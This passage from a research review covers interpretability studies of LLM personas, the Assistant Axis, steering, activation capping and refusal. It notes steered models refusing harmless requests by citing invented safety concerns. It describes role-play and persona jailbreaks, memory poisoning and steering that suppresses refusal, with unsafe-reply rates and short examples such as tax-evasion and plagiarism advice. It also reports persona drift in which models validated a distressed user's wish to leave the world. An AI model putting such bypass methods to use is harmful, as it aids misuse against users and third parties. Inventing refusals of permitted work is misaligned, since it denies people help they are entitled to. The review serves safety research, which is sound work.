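| Gemma 2 27B | Mostly nonhuman, often with a software-like name | Mystical, theatrical prose |
| Qwen 3 32B | Mostly human, with a birthplace or career | More invented lives, then mystical prose |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Human and nonhuman about equally | Mystical, theatrical prose |

The mystical style appeared even in ordinary roles. Llama, as an engineer, described its work as improving the harmony of the cosmos. Anthropic suggests in its summary of the study that this style may be the average of all role-playing taken to an extreme. That is plausible, because the axis is computed by subtracting an average over hundreds of roles, and no particular character lies at its far end. But strong steering can also push activations outside the range a model normally uses, so the style may partly result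 from disrupting the model. When Lu and colleagues steered Qwen with the first principal component instead, it invented human lives more often and wrote mystical prose less often.

Steering a model away from its assistant character would make it more likely to take on another identity, but the prompt would still have to specify that identity, such as a con artist for a novel.

### Redirected answers under harmful personas

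The second steering experiment used persona prompts that cast the model as someone likely to help with one of 44 kinds of harm, such as academic cheating or disinformation. Lu and colleagues sampled 1,100 pairs of a persona prompt and a related question. A judge model labelled the replies, and its labels matched a human's on 91.6% of a sample of 200.

The unsafe-response rate was between 65.3% and 88.5% with the persona prompts, depending on the model, and between 0.5% and 4.5% with the questions alone. Some of the questions are innocent on their own, so the low rate without a persona does not mean that the models refused nearly all of them. For example, one prompt casts the model as a business owner who evades taxes, and the question is how to reduce overhead costs. In character, Qwen recommended offshore shell companies. The persona therefore gave the question some of its harmful meaning,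 as well as making the model willing to help.

Steering towards the assistant greatly reduced harmful replies, but refusals increased only slightly, and only in some models. In most cases the model still engaged with the question and gave a harmless answer. Llama, playing an eco-extremist, had suggested vandalism and cyberattacks as ways to disrupt businesses. After steering, it suggested boycotts and reports to regulators. Qwen, playing a tax evader, began to talk about negotiating with suppliers and managing inventory.

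Adding the refusal direction makes models decline outright. If steering along the Assistant Axis worked mainly by strengthening a refusal gate, refusals should have risen about as much as harmful replies fell. They rose only slightly, which suggests that the assistant's harmlessness is a broader disposition and that refusal is only one form of it. This fits the trait account of refusal better than the gate account. Both interventions lower the rate of unsafe responses, so an experiment that reported only that rate would miss the difference.

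Some of the redirected answers may instead occur because steering weakens the influence of the persona prompt, so the model answers as if it had been given no role. In one published example, Qwen played the head of a human trafficking network and was asked how it identified targets. The steered reply gave generic advice on recruiting employees. A character that recognised the danger would probably have refused or issued a warning, so this reply looks more like a misunderstanding than a moral choice. This explanation still attributes the change to the persona rather than to a separate refusal mechanism.

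Steering away from the assistant had a much smaller effect. It raised the rate of harmful replies slightly, and at high strengths the text deteriorated. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, found the same imbalance when they gave Qwen3-32B a harmful persona prompt in nine languages. Without steering, 51.1% of replies gave clear and useful help with the harmful request. Steering towards the assistant lowered this to 22.9%, while steering away raised it only to 57.7%. The persona prompt may already have moved the model most of the way from the assistant, or distance from the assistant may do little by itself to increase harmful replies.

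### Angels, demons and distance from the assistant

Lu and colleagues used two-turn conversations to test how well distance from the assistant predicts harm. In the first turn, the model received one of the 275 role prompts and answered one of ten harmless questions. They recorded the position of its reply on the axis, then asked it a harmful question in the second turn. They tested 440 harmful questions after each of the 2,750 possible first turns.

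The further the first reply was from the assistant character, the more often the second reply was harmful, with a correlation of 0.39 to 0.52. Position on the axis therefore accounts for about 15% to 27% of the variation in harmful replies (the correlation squared). The role itself is an obvious candidate to explain some of the rest, because an angel and a demon are about equally far from the assistant, but the model gave harmful replies more often when playing the demon.

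Replies near the assistant end were very rarely followed by harmful ones. Staying close to the assistant character seems to protect against harm, whereas farther away, harm seems to depend on which character the model has adopted. The trait account predicts this if a good character can have its own reasons to decline. But the judge counted harmful replies, not refusals, so it is unclear whether the angel refused the questions or answered them harmlessly.

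The axis can also hide overlap between the assistant and a role, because it reduces a character to one number. *Many Are My Names* (Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) found evidence of this overlap by using sparse autoencoders to compare the features active in Gemma-3-4B when it replied as the default assistant, played a role, or wrote a story about a character. Across three layers, the assistant shared 98 features with the played roles but only 12 with the stories.

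Strengthening some features brought out the assistant. For example, the model would stop playing a character and describe how it would play it. With three of these four features, this happened even after the character had spoken. In the middle and late layers, these features were inactive in the stories but partly active in role-play. Danilov and colleagues, who ran these experiments, confirmed their main findings in Llama-3.1-8B.

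These results support the idea that the assistant remains present while it plays someone else, which could explain why a role-played villain often lacks guile. If so, villains should be more convincing in stories than in role-play. Danilov and colleagues did not test this, and their four roles (a janitor, an English teacher, a factory robot and a dog) gave the assistant little to object to.

### Persona drift

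A model can also move away from the default assistant when nobody has asked it to play a character. This is called persona drift. To measure it, Lu and colleagues had another language model act as the user in conversations about coding, writing, emotional problems and the philosophy of AI. They ran 100 conversations of up to 15 turns on each subject and repeated the experiment with three different models as the user.

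All three target models drifted from the assistant character in conversations about emotional problems and philosophy, but hardly at all in coding. They also stayed fairly close to it in writing tasks, although Gemma drifted somewhat, probably because users asked for particular literary voices.

The user's latest message seems to matter more than the length of the conversation. Lu and colleagues used vectors representing the meaning of each message to predict the position of the model's next reply. The vectors explained 53% to 77% of the variation in position, but only 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. Requests for checklists, technical explanations and edits kept models near the assistant character. Models moved away from it when users disclosed distress or pressed them to describe their inner experience. The earlier conversation still had an indirect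 influence because it shaped the user's messages.

In one conversation, the first message cast Qwen as a broker of inside information, and Qwen then answered several unethical requests. After the user asked for ordinary explanations, such as how a hobby trader should research investments, Qwen's activations returned to the assistant's normal range. Qwen then refused a request about a fake passport in half of the repeated runs, even though the persona prompt was still in the conversation. The trait account predicts this, but the passport request was new, and Qwen might have refused it more often than the earlier requests anyway.

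A model that drifts from its assistant character can cause harm even when the user requests nothing harmful. In a simulated conversation about AI consciousness, Qwen began with cautious answers and ended by calling the user, whose relatives were worried, a pioneer of a new kind of mind. In another, Llama endorsed a distressed user's wish to leave the world behind. A mechanism that only checked requests for dangerous content could easily miss such cases, because the harm came from the model's poor judgement.

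Models can still drift during long coding sessions. *ContextEcho* (2026) studied models working as coding agents and found that their answers to test questions changed over such sessions. It also tested separately whether the models kept to a required output format. Both tests measure behaviour, so the drift may not lie along the Assistant Axis.

### Activation capping

Constant steering towards the assistant changes every reply, including those that need no correction, and may reduce a model's abilities. Lu and colleagues therefore developed activation capping, which intervenes only when an activation is too far from the assistant end:

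h' = h − v · min(h · v − τ, 0)

Here v is the Assistant Axis scaled to length 1, h · v is the activation's position along it, and τ is the lowest position the cap allows.

Suppose v = (0.6, 0.8) and τ = 4. The activation (1, 2) has position 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.2, which is 1.8 below the floor. The formula adds 1.8 × (0.6, 0.8) and gives (2.08, 3.44), whose position is 4. The activation (5, 5) has position 7, which is above the floor, so the minimum in the formula is 0 and the activation stays the same.

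Lu and colleagues set τ close to the default assistant's average position and applied the cap to 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. Harmful replies to the persona prompts fell by nearly 60%, though Anthropic's summary gives a reduction of roughly 50%. Scores on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence stayed about the same, and a few settings slightly improved some of them.

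The researchers chose the layers and the threshold by comparing performance on the same kinds of tests that produced the 60% figure, which may make that figure somewhat optimistic. They did not report capping results for Gemma. Even a 60% reduction would leave many harmful replies, since it would lower an unsafe-response rate of 65.3% to about 26% and one of 88.5% to about 35%.

In the conversation about inside information, the capped Qwen still accepted the role of the broker, but it refused the unethical requests or suggested legal alternatives. It kept some of the character's voice without acting on his values. This is useful for safety, but it can also weaken the portrayal of a villain. None of the four ability tests measured how well a capped model plays a character.

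A cap calibrated in one language may not suit another. Yoo and colleagues computed a separate Assistant Axis for each of 31 languages in Qwen3-32B. Cosine similarity with the English axis ranged from 0.378 for Swahili to 0.911 for Spanish. Two separate computations of the same axis had a similarity of 0.969 in English and 0.886 in Swahili, so noise is unlikely to explain the whole difference between the English and Swahili axes.

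In languages with less text on the web, the default assistant was generally closer to the role-playing end of the English axis. In all 30 languages other than English, its average position fell below the English cap. The cap would therefore tend to alter ordinary replies in those languages, although Yoo and colleagues did not test how this affects the text. The English axis still worked for steering. Steering away from the assistant with a language's own axis increased harmful help by only 2.1 percentage points more than steering with the English one. The study used machine translations that no native speaker had checked.

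Wang and colleagues, by contrast, found that refusal directions were roughly parallel across languages. If refusal depended only on how close the model is to its assistant character, refusal and assistant directions should vary between languages in similar ways. The two studies used different models, so the comparison is only suggestive.

### Traces of the assistant before post-training

Pre-trained models can help show which parts of the character existed before refusal training. Lu and colleagues repeated their analysis on the pre-trained version of Gemma 2 27B, using role-play replies that the post-trained version had written. The two models' first three components had cosine similarities of 0.93, 0.87 and 0.83. Their vectors for each role had a similarity above 0.99.

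This shows that the pre-trained model already distinguishes the characters in much the same way. Because the post-trained model wrote all the text, the result does not show that the pre-trained model would produce the assistant by itself. Two closely related networks should have similar activations when they read identical text.

A second experiment avoided this problem by having pre-trained models generate their own text. Lu and colleagues took the axis from the post-trained versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B and used it to steer the pre-trained versions. The models completed openings such as "My job is to" and "I would describe myself as", with 400 completions per opening at each steering strength.

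Steering towards the assistant produced more speakers with supportive or professional jobs, such as therapists and consultants, and fewer with a religious purpose. The speakers also described themselves more often as friendly, kind or helpful. Gemma's speakers also became less outgoing and less anxious, while Llama's became less creative and less curious. Lu and colleagues conclude that the assistant inherits mainly from helpful human characters and acquires other associations, such as being an AI, during post-training.

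The experiment shows an early origin for the assistant's helpfulness, but it did not measure refusal, which may have a different origin. Reblitz-Richardson found that the refusal direction in OLMo-3-7B was largely new after post-training. A model could therefore have an assistant character built from older human characters and a refusal mechanism that developers added later.

Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, found stronger evidence that character traits form early. They computed directions for evil, sycophancy, impoliteness and humour from text that OLMo-3-7B had written at 17 points during pre-training. Usable directions appeared within the first 0.22% of training. These early directions could still steer the finished assistant, even though their cosine similarity with the directions at the end of pre-training was only about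 0.3. The effect of steering towards evil levelled off early, while humour had barely emerged by the end of pre-training.

Post-training then changed how strongly the directions affected behaviour. Training on example dialogues weakened only the effect of the impoliteness direction. The effects of the evil and sycophancy directions fell at the next stage, preference training. Jun and colleagues saw a larger OLMo model's portrayal of immoral characters collapse at the same stage. Preference training therefore seems to suppress bad characters the model has already learned, without erasing them.

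Some of what post-training adds seems to centre on the assistant. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) reports that post-trained models, unlike pre-trained ones, can recognise when they are producing their own text, and interprets this ability as recognition of the assistant character.

But the effects of preference training can extend beyond the assistant character. Marks and colleagues had found a preference for harmless tasks in Claude's predictions of a user's coin toss. *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) looked for the same preference. Standard post-training scores only the assistant's words, so a preference that belonged only to the assistant should not affect predictions of what the user writes. In OLMo 3, the bias appeared at the preference-training stage in the ordinary assistant, but at no stage in the version trained to reason.

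## How character directions act on refusal

In *The Assistant Axis*, steering towards the default assistant changed which character answered, and harmless replies replaced harmful ones with few extra refusals. A character direction could also change how the model interprets a request, so that the model no longer represents it as harmful. Alternatively, the model could still represent the request as harmful and compute a refusal, but the character direction could keep that refusal out of the reply.

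If a character direction changes how the model interprets a request, it should weaken the harm signal that Zhao and colleagues found at the end of the request. If it instead blocks refusal, it should leave that signal intact. If it changes the model's character, it should alter the voice and values of the reply as well as the refusal rate.

The refusal rate alone cannot separate them, since very different directions can change it by similar amounts, as Joad and colleagues found.

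### The model's picture of the user

The earliest evidence concerned the user's character rather than the model's. In *Who's asking?*, Ghandeharioun, Yuan and colleagues (2024) tested whether Llama 2 13B would answer harmful requests more readily for some kinds of user than for others. Their "user personas", meaning the model's impressions of the person it is talking to, included curious, altruistic and law-abiding users and their opposites.

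Llama refused almost all ordinary harmful requests, so Ghandeharioun and colleagues had another language model reword them to make the harm less obvious. Llama then answered 39% of 100 test requests. Subtracting a vector representing a selfish user raised this to 52%. The best attempt to steer refusal directly raised it only to about 42%.

This comparison understates what direct steering can do. Ghandeharioun and colleagues computed their refusal vector from yes-or-no questions about declining to answer. Arditi and colleagues computed theirs from harmful and harmless requests the same year and removed far more refusals. Ghandeharioun and colleagues' refusal vector also had a cosine similarity of 0.88 with the selfish-user vector, so the two interventions overlapped heavily. Some of that overlap probably came from the question format, since vectors computed from the answer "Yes" resembled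 one another regardless of the question's topic.

Describing the user in words had a different effect from steering. Most statements of antisocial traits made the model answer less often, but among the prosocial traits, only curiosity clearly made it answer more. The statements also tended to increase refusals of harmless requests, while steering mainly affected harmful ones. Ghandeharioun and colleagues suspect that the model treats users as less trustworthy when they describe themselves as virtuous.

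To see why steering worked, the researchers copied activations from the steered model into a second prompt that asked it to explain the user's motives. The explanations became more charitable after they subtracted the selfish-user vector. For example, the model explained that a user requesting misinformation about a current event was interested in a fictional study that would make readers think critically.

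This suggests that the user persona changes how the model interprets a request, but the copied activations still contained the effect of the steering vector. When Ghandeharioun and colleagues steered the neutral phrase "They are likely to" in the same way, the model described people who ask for consent and protect privacy. Some of the charitable interpretation may therefore have come from the vector rather than a new reading of the request. The researchers also found that content the model withheld could persist in its internal representations.

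### Inferred intent in newer models

*User Persona Subspaces Modulate Refusal Behavior in Language Models* (2026) divides the model's representation of the user into knowledge, intent, emotion and belief, each with several subcategories. These representations form distinct low-dimensional subspaces, which are regions of activation space spanned by a few directions, rather than one general user direction. An activation's position along directions within these subspaces predicts whether the model will refuse a prompt. Moving activations along these directions changes the user profile the model infers, which shows that they causally affect the profile but not that they affect refusal.

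Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, tested the effect on refusal directly. They first asked a model multiple-choice questions about the user after it had read a conversation. They then trained two linear maps, A and B, to pass the model's impression to a copy that saw only the questions:

v = Ah and h' = h + Bv

In the first equation, h is an activation from the model that processed the conversation, and v is that activation compressed to 128 numbers. In the second equation, h is an activation in the copy. Training adjusts the maps so that the copy's answers match the original model's. The copy isn't given the conversation, so its information about the user has to come through v.

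Holmov and colleagues then edited v to see how the model's answers changed. In Llama-3.1-8B, steering through these maps changed 78% of the answers about the targeted trait, compared with 21% for ordinary activation steering and 13% for a random vector. Editing v also changed 37% of the answers about other traits.

Four traits had almost the same direction, with an average cosine similarity of 0.91: good or bad intent, trust in AI, tolerance for its errors, and a friendly or hostile manner. Different kinds of user information could still have separate subspaces, since the part that matters for refusal could lie along one line.

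When Holmov and colleagues shifted Llama's inference about the user's intent from adversarial towards benign, its refusals of harmful requests fell from 98% to 62%, with the requests unchanged. Random vectors and changes to the inferred gender had much weaker effects. Refusal levelled off well above zero, so the model seems to weigh both who is asking and what they ask.

The intent direction may represent the request rather than the user. A harmful request is itself evidence of bad intent, and the training data included about 31,000 adversarial prompts, so the intent direction may overlap with the harmfulness direction. Neither the random vectors nor the gender edit tests for this overlap.

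In the same experiments, Holmov and colleagues trained probes on explicit statements about a user. The probes were nearly perfect on similar statements but did poorly on natural conversations. In Llama, their F1 score fell from 0.99 to 0.43. The vectors in *Who's asking?* also came from explicit statements, so they may differ from how a model represents a user during an ordinary conversation.

Assistants with long-term memory keep information about the user between conversations. In tests where malicious users could plant misleading memories, *Beyond Similarity* (2026) reports an average unsafe-response rate of 3.9% without memory and about 18% to 25% with it. The assistant could treat the memories as evidence that a harmful request had a harmless purpose. *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (2026) found that this kind of effect depends heavily on what the user's profile contains.

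### What happens to the harm signal during role-play

Role-play often leaves the model's representation of harm largely intact. In *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026) gave four models with 7 to 14 billion weights pairs of harmful and harmless requests on the same topics, presenting each request alone and within four role-play set-ups. The models refused between 41% and 99.4% of the harmful requests presented alone, depending on the model and the test set, but only between 0% and 10.4% of those presented in role-play.

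Chowdhury and colleagues then took the difference of means between harmful and harmless requests, once over the words of the request and once at the markers that open the assistant's reply. With r as this difference without role-play and δ as the difference with it, they measured how much of the original difference remained:

ρ = (δ · r) / (r · r)

For instance, if r = (3, 4), a role-play difference of (4, 2) gives 20/25 = 0.8, so most of the original difference remains. A role-play difference of (0.5, 0.25) gives 2.5/25 = 0.1, so nearly all of the original difference is gone.

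In the late layers, for requests that the models normally refused but answered during role-play, the measured score was about 0.75 to 0.80 over the request but only about 0.09 to 0.14 at the markers. Where the models still refused during role-play, the score at the markers was about 0.26 to 0.30. The models therefore still distinguished harmful from harmless requests, but much less of the distinction reached the point where the reply begins. Chua and colleagues reported a similar pattern for a persona-based disguise.

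One flaw in the comparison is that the Llama and Qwen models had a standard system message only when there was no role-play. Gemma showed the same pattern with no system message in either case, so the missing message is unlikely to explain it.

Changing the activations at the markers could restore refusal, which is good evidence that this position matters. But the changes often made the models refuse harmless requests too. When Chowdhury and colleagues steered against the effect of the fictional scenario, refusals of harmless requests rose by 33.5 percentage points in Llama and 87.4 in Gemma.

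These set-ups also combined the persona with a scenario and task instructions. Adding the persona to the other two increased harmful compliance by 12.4 points on average. Adding the scenario to the instructions increased it by 38.4 points, and adding the instructions to the scenario increased it by 53.7. The persona had less room to increase compliance because the scenario and instructions had already raised it. Even so, a drop in refusal during role-play is weak evidence that the character itself caused it.

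### Blocking refusal in the late layers

Zhong and Li isolated the character by steering the models rather than prompting them to role-play. They computed a compliant persona direction by comparing activations under instructions to share information and under instructions to withhold it. They then added the direction in a late layer of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B and tested the models on 313 harmful requests.

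To find out where the persona acted, they combined this steering with other interventions. The table shows how often each model refused.

| Intervention | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.4% | 69.0% |
| Compliant persona | 1.6% | 31.9% |
| Persona, with refusal added in an early layer | 2.6% | 23.0% |
| Persona, with refusal added in two late layers | 65.5% | 70.0% |
| Persona, then ablated in the same layer | 96.8% | 67.1% |
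| Persona, then ablated two layers later | 85.9% | 75.7% |
| Persona, with a random direction ablated two layers later | 1.6% | 32.3% |

Adding the refusal direction after the persona restored many refusals, but adding it early did not help. Adding it early should have helped if the model had failed to compute a refusal, so Zhong and Li conclude that the model computes the refusal as usual and that the persona stops it from reaching the reply.

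The ablation results support this, but some are more informative than others. Removing the persona direction at the layer where the experimenters added it mostly undoes the intervention, so a return to the original refusal rate is unsurprising. Removing it two layers later is a better test, because the layers in between have already processed the altered activations. In Llama, this restored refusals to 85.9%, while removing a random direction at the same point left them at 1.6%, so the effect depends on the persona direction specifically.

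The experiment is weaker evidence about where a persona would normally act, because Zhong and Li added the direction in a late layer, after the earlier layers had processed the request as usual. A persona prompt is present from the start and could affect those earlier layers too.

Adding refusal early was also a poor test in Llama. The judges labelled 95.8% of the replies harmful compliance, but the replies averaged only 0.01 out of 3 on a separate measure of harmful information, so they were not ordinary compliance. Zhong and Li acknowledge that early addition can cause a separate kind of failure, and they base their main claim on the ablation results.

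Another weakness is that the persona direction may partly represent answering versus refusing rather than a character, because the contrasting instructions included some to refuse. Zhong and Li argue that the persona direction does not simply cancel the refusal direction, because the cosine similarity between the two is only −0.18 in Llama and −0.28 in Qwen. But even at −0.18, a component equal to 18% of the persona vector's length points against refusal, so strong steering could still cancel part of the refusal signal.

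The compliant persona's direction was nearly perpendicular to the Assistant Axis but pointed very slightly towards the default assistant, with a cosine similarity of 0.10 in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen. The refusal direction was also nearly perpendicular to the axis, at −0.12 in Llama and −0.06 in Qwen. In these models, a character can apparently stop refusing without becoming less like the assistant in other ways.

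Zhong and Li counted a reply as degenerate if it was neither a recognised refusal nor judged harmful, so the category may include harmless redirections as well as gibberish. Even without steering, 25.9% of Qwen's replies fell into it. The steered models also answered all 50 harmless requests coherently, so steering had not damaged their writing in general.

In other settings, removing a persona does not restore refusal. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) studied role-play in models that do not use the standard transformer design and some that do. Suppressing the persona direction alone left an unsafe-response rate of 79.5%, and strengthening refusal alone left 38.0%. Doing both reduced the rate to 17.5%. The combination worked only partially in a transformer that was vulnerable to role-play.

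The geometry also differed between the designs. The role-play persona direction had a negative similarity with the refusal direction in every non-transformer model and a positive one in the transformers, while Zhong and Li found a negative similarity in two transformers. The directions need not match, because a role-play prompt and a compliant persona are different interventions. The role-play persona also came from text, which can affect the model in many ways at once, whereas Zhong and Li removed a single vector they had added themselves.

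### A preference direction that depends on the persona

In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) repeatedly gave Gemma-3-27B pairs of tasks and had it pick one from each pair to complete. From these choices they estimated a utility for each of 6,000 tasks, which is higher for tasks the model tends to prefer. They then trained a probe to predict the utilities from activations at the end of each task's prompt. On new tasks, the probe's predictions correlated with the measured utilities at about 0.87.

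The probe gives a direction, which Gilg and colleagues call the preference vector. To test whether it influences choices, they added a multiple of it to the activations for the first of two tasks and subtracted the same multiple from those for the second. Raising the multiple from its lowest (negative) setting to its highest increased the probability of choosing the first task from about 1% to 99%. A random vector had no effect.

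The direction also predicted the preferences of other characters. Gilg and colleagues wrote prompts for six personas, including an evil one that takes pleasure in suffering. The evil persona's preferences had a correlation of −0.15 with the assistant's. If the probe had measured only what the assistant likes, its predictions for the evil persona should have correlated negatively with that persona's preferences. Instead, the correlation was +0.24, which is weak but positive.

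They then asked the model for harmful help instead of offering it a choice. Without steering, it complied with none of the requests, even with the evil persona in the prompt. Steering along the preference vector raised compliance to 95% under the evil persona but only to 45% for the default assistant. Stronger steering raised the assistant's compliance to 65%.

A judge also rated how evil the replies sounded. On questions about the model itself, steering raised the evil persona's average rating from 3.14 to 4.9 but left the assistant's at about 1, the bottom of the scale, so the vector does not represent evil itself. The same steering made a contrarian persona more contrarian. Gilg and colleagues infer that the vector amplifies whichever persona is active, and that the extra harmful compliance follows from this.

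Amplification explains the evil persona's behavior better than the assistant's. If refusing harmful requests is part of the assistant's character, amplifying that character should produce more refusals. Instead, the assistant complied with more harmful requests, without any sign of malice. A simpler possibility is that the vector makes the model value whatever task it is given. This would also fit the result when Gilg and colleagues steered in the opposite direction and the assistant refused harmless requests, citing invented safety concerns. But strong positive steering sometimes made the model turn down tasks as beneath it, which fits neither explanation neatly.

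The evil persona may also have received higher ratings partly because steering suppressed refusal. Gilg and colleagues chose the questions about the model itself because they contained nothing harmful to refuse. Yet in their published example, the unsteered model declined to play the evil character when asked what makes a meaningful life, while the steered model answered in character. The vector may have amplified the persona or removed the assistant's objection to playing it.

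They also considered whether the vector simply makes the model follow the persona prompt more closely. Their strongest evidence against this is that steering could make the evil persona choose a helpful task over a harmful one, contrary to its prompt. The steering still worked when they moved the persona prompt to an earlier turn of the conversation.

The preference vector can strongly influence the model, but the model does not seem to depend on it when choosing. When Gilg and colleagues ablated the vector, 98% to 99% of choices stayed the same. Ablating random directions changed more of them.

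### Where the explanations conflict

The studies of user personas place the effect in the model's interpretation of the request, while Zhong and Li place it after the model has computed a refusal. Both could be right, because the user's character and the model's character provide different information. If the model believes that a novelist is asking for a con artist's speech, the user's occupation is evidence about how the speech will be used, but the model's role as a con artist is not. Chowdhury and colleagues' results fit this distinction, since role-play left most of the harm signal in place.

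The timing may also reflect where the experimenters chose to intervene. Ghandeharioun and colleagues got the largest effects in the early-to-middle layers, before the model had finished processing the request. Zhong and Li intervened much later. A vector can affect only later computation, so both groups were likely to find an effect near where they intervened. Reply inversion, a task in which the model has to say whether a request is harmful, could help settle this. If the model still answers "Certainly" to harmful requests under persona steering, the persona has not changed its judgement.

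Zhong and Li also disagree with Gilg and colleagues about whether the persona controls refusal or refusal controls the persona. For Zhong and Li, the persona controls whether a refusal appears. In Gilg and colleagues' experiments with the evil persona, a refusal kept the persona from appearing until steering removed the refusal. Both could be right if the assistant's refusal and the prompted character compete to determine the reply, and steering can change which one prevails. This does not explain why the assistant complied more often when the prompt contained no competing character.

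These results fit better with a separate refusal signal whose effect on the reply depends on the character than with the simple gate or trait account. A separate gate should work the same way under every character, but a persona direction nearly eliminated refusal in Llama (the effect was much weaker in Qwen). If refusal were just one of the assistant's traits, its direction should lie closer to the Assistant Axis than Zhong and Li found. The evidence comes largely from one study of two small models.

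There is little evidence from larger models. Holmov and colleagues tested the effect of inferred intent on refusal only in an 8-billion-parameter model. Gilg and colleagues repeated part of their study on Qwen-3.5-122B, where the probe predicted preferences even better than in Gemma, but steering barely changed the model's choices. The difference between the two steering extremes was 0.06, compared with 0.94 in Gemma. This was a pilot with ten pairs of tasks, and the larger model uses only some of its parameters for each token, which may make it harder to steer.

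Sharing between personas was weaker in the larger model too. When Gilg and colleagues fine-tuned it into a sadist, the predictions of the probe trained on the assistant had a correlation of only −0.10 with the sadist's preferences. In Llama-3.1-8B, a probe trained on the ordinary model's activations partly carried over to all 11 character-trained versions they tested. Small models may reuse one representation of preference for many characters, while larger models use more separate representations. But the two experiments also used different training methods and characters, so model size may not explain the difference.

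## The same character prompted and steered

*Persona Non Grata* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compares how often a model helps with harmful requests when it is given the same character by prompt and by steering, using 25 personality profiles. In one small model, a conscientious and agreeable persona was among the safest when prompted and the most dangerous when steered. If refusal depends on character, such a persona should be safe however the model acquires it.

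### Twenty-five personality profiles

The profiles use the Big Five, a standard psychological model that describes personality by openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (proneness to anxiety and other negative emotions). Ten profiles set one trait high or low and keep the others moderate. Another ten combine several traits, four represent Machiavellianism, narcissism, psychopathy and a mixture of the three, and the last is a neutral baseline.

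For prompting, Li and colleagues described each profile in about 50 words. In a second version they added five harmless sample dialogues in which the persona speaks. For steering, they computed a vector for each trait from 200 pairs of sentences that matched in length and topic but showed a high or a low level of the trait. They scaled all the vectors to the same length and added them together for profiles with several traits:

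h' = h + α(d₁v̂₁ + d₂v̂₂ + …)

Here each v̂ is a trait vector, and d is +1 for a high level of the trait and −1 for a low one. Steering towards low conscientiousness is therefore the exact opposite of steering towards high conscientiousness.

Four models then answered about 380 harmful requests on subjects such as medicine, fraud and computer security, and the classifier Llama Guard 3 labelled the replies. The table shows the rate of unsafe responses for the neutral prompt and the average rate for the other 24 profiles under each method.

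| Model | Neutral prompt | Persona prompt | Persona prompt with sample dialogues | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.3% | 17.3% | 5.9% | 61.8% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 10.7% | 31.6% | 2.8% | 10.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 2.8% | 25.2% | 22.5% | 9.4% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 4.3% | 28.9% | 23.0% | 3.5% |

Under persona prompts, the profiles ranked similarly by rate of unsafe replies across the four models, with correlations between 0.71 and 0.96. Careless and psychopathic personas were near the top, and kind ones were near the bottom. Models would produce this pattern if they inferred from the description what such a person would do. The label also affected the replies. The Machiavellian and narcissistic profiles have identical trait settings, but the Machiavellian prompt led to fewer unsafe replies in Llama (23.5% against 35.0%) and more in Gemma (51.3% against 39.9%). Steering doesn't use the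 label, and both profiles produced unsafe replies 59.8% of the time in steered Llama.

The sample dialogues made Llama and Gemma much safer, perhaps because any harmless conversation leads a model to respond in its usual manner. To test this, Li and colleagues gave Llama neutral dialogues with no persona, and its rate fell slightly below the baseline, to 2.8%. But this control may not have been free of personas. Li and colleagues used the same neutral dialogues for all 25 profiles, so the rates should have been similar, yet the rate was 9.1% for the careless profile and 0.6% for the conscientious and agreeable one.

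### A kind persona that complies

Llama gave unsafe replies to 3.8% of requests when prompted with the conscientious and agreeable persona and to 81.8% when steered toward it with a vector. The rate rose in all eight subject areas. When someone asked how to plagiarise without getting caught, the prompted persona declined in a sentence, while the steered one called plagiarism a vital part of academic work and began a list of strategies. The careless persona's rate fell from 41.4% when prompted to 29.5% when steered. Asked the same question about plagiarism, it gave rambling, half-embarrassed help when prompted and curtly refused when steered.

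The kind persona was only narrowly the most dangerous. Steering towards high openness gave 81.0%, and two other profiles exceeded 77%. The wider pattern is also weaker than these two cases suggest. Across all 24 profiles, the rank correlation between prompted and steered rates was −0.371 (p = 0.074), which is not statistically significant by the usual standard.

The reversal did not appear in Gemma or the larger Qwen model. In Gemma the kind persona scored 12.3% when prompted and 11.5% when steered, and in Qwen3.5-27B it scored 6.8% and 1.5%. The smaller Qwen model showed a weaker reversal, with the kind persona rising from 7.5% when prompted to 23.5% when steered, and a conscientious, outgoing and disagreeable persona rising from 10.0% to 44.5%.

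The steering may have been too weak to affect Gemma and the larger Qwen, although Li and colleagues suggest that these models have defences that resist it. In Gemma, every steered profile scored between 9.5% and 11.7%, close to the neutral prompt's 10.7%. In the larger Qwen, the scores ranged from 1.5% to 5.2%, around a baseline of 4.3%. Li and colleagues used vectors of the same length in every model, although the typical length of an activation varies greatly between models, and they checked only in Llama that steering produced the intended personality. Maiya and colleagues had found steered personas very robust in a smaller Gemma model. Li and colleagues' results are therefore poor evidence about how a convincingly steered persona would behave in these two models.

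### Trait vectors and the refusal direction

Li and colleagues explain the reversal in Llama by the angle between the trait vectors and the refusal direction. Steering with strength α along a trait vector v̂ changes an activation's position on the refusal direction r̂ by

Δ = α cos(v̂, r̂)

Suppose a trait's vector has a cosine of −0.3 with the refusal direction. Steering towards the trait with α = 4 moves the activation by 4 × (−0.3) = −1.2 along that direction, which makes it less like the activations of requests the model refuses. Steering towards a virtue can also weaken refusal if its vector has a negative cosine with the refusal direction, because the calculation doesn't depend on what the trait means to a reader.

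In Llama, conscientiousness had the most negative average cosine with refusal (−0.164), followed by agreeableness (−0.105), openness (−0.090) and extraversion (−0.025). Neuroticism's was positive (+0.079). These cosines are small, but most are too large to be chance. In the same model, Zhong and Li measured a cosine of only 0.015 between refusal and a random vector.

The published rates allow a test of this explanation, because many profiles have an exact opposite. The second column below sums each profile's cosines to give the change in refusal position per unit of strength. If the geometry were the whole explanation, steering toward the opposite profile would strengthen refusal and leave the unsafe-response rate near the baseline of about 3%.

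| Llama steered towards | Sum of cosines with refusal | Unsafe-response rate | Rate when steered the opposite way |
|---|---|---|---|
| High openness | −0.090 | 81.0% | 40.7% |
| High conscientiousness | −0.164 | 77.2% | 29.5% |
| High extraversion | −0.025 | 48.0% | 62.5% |
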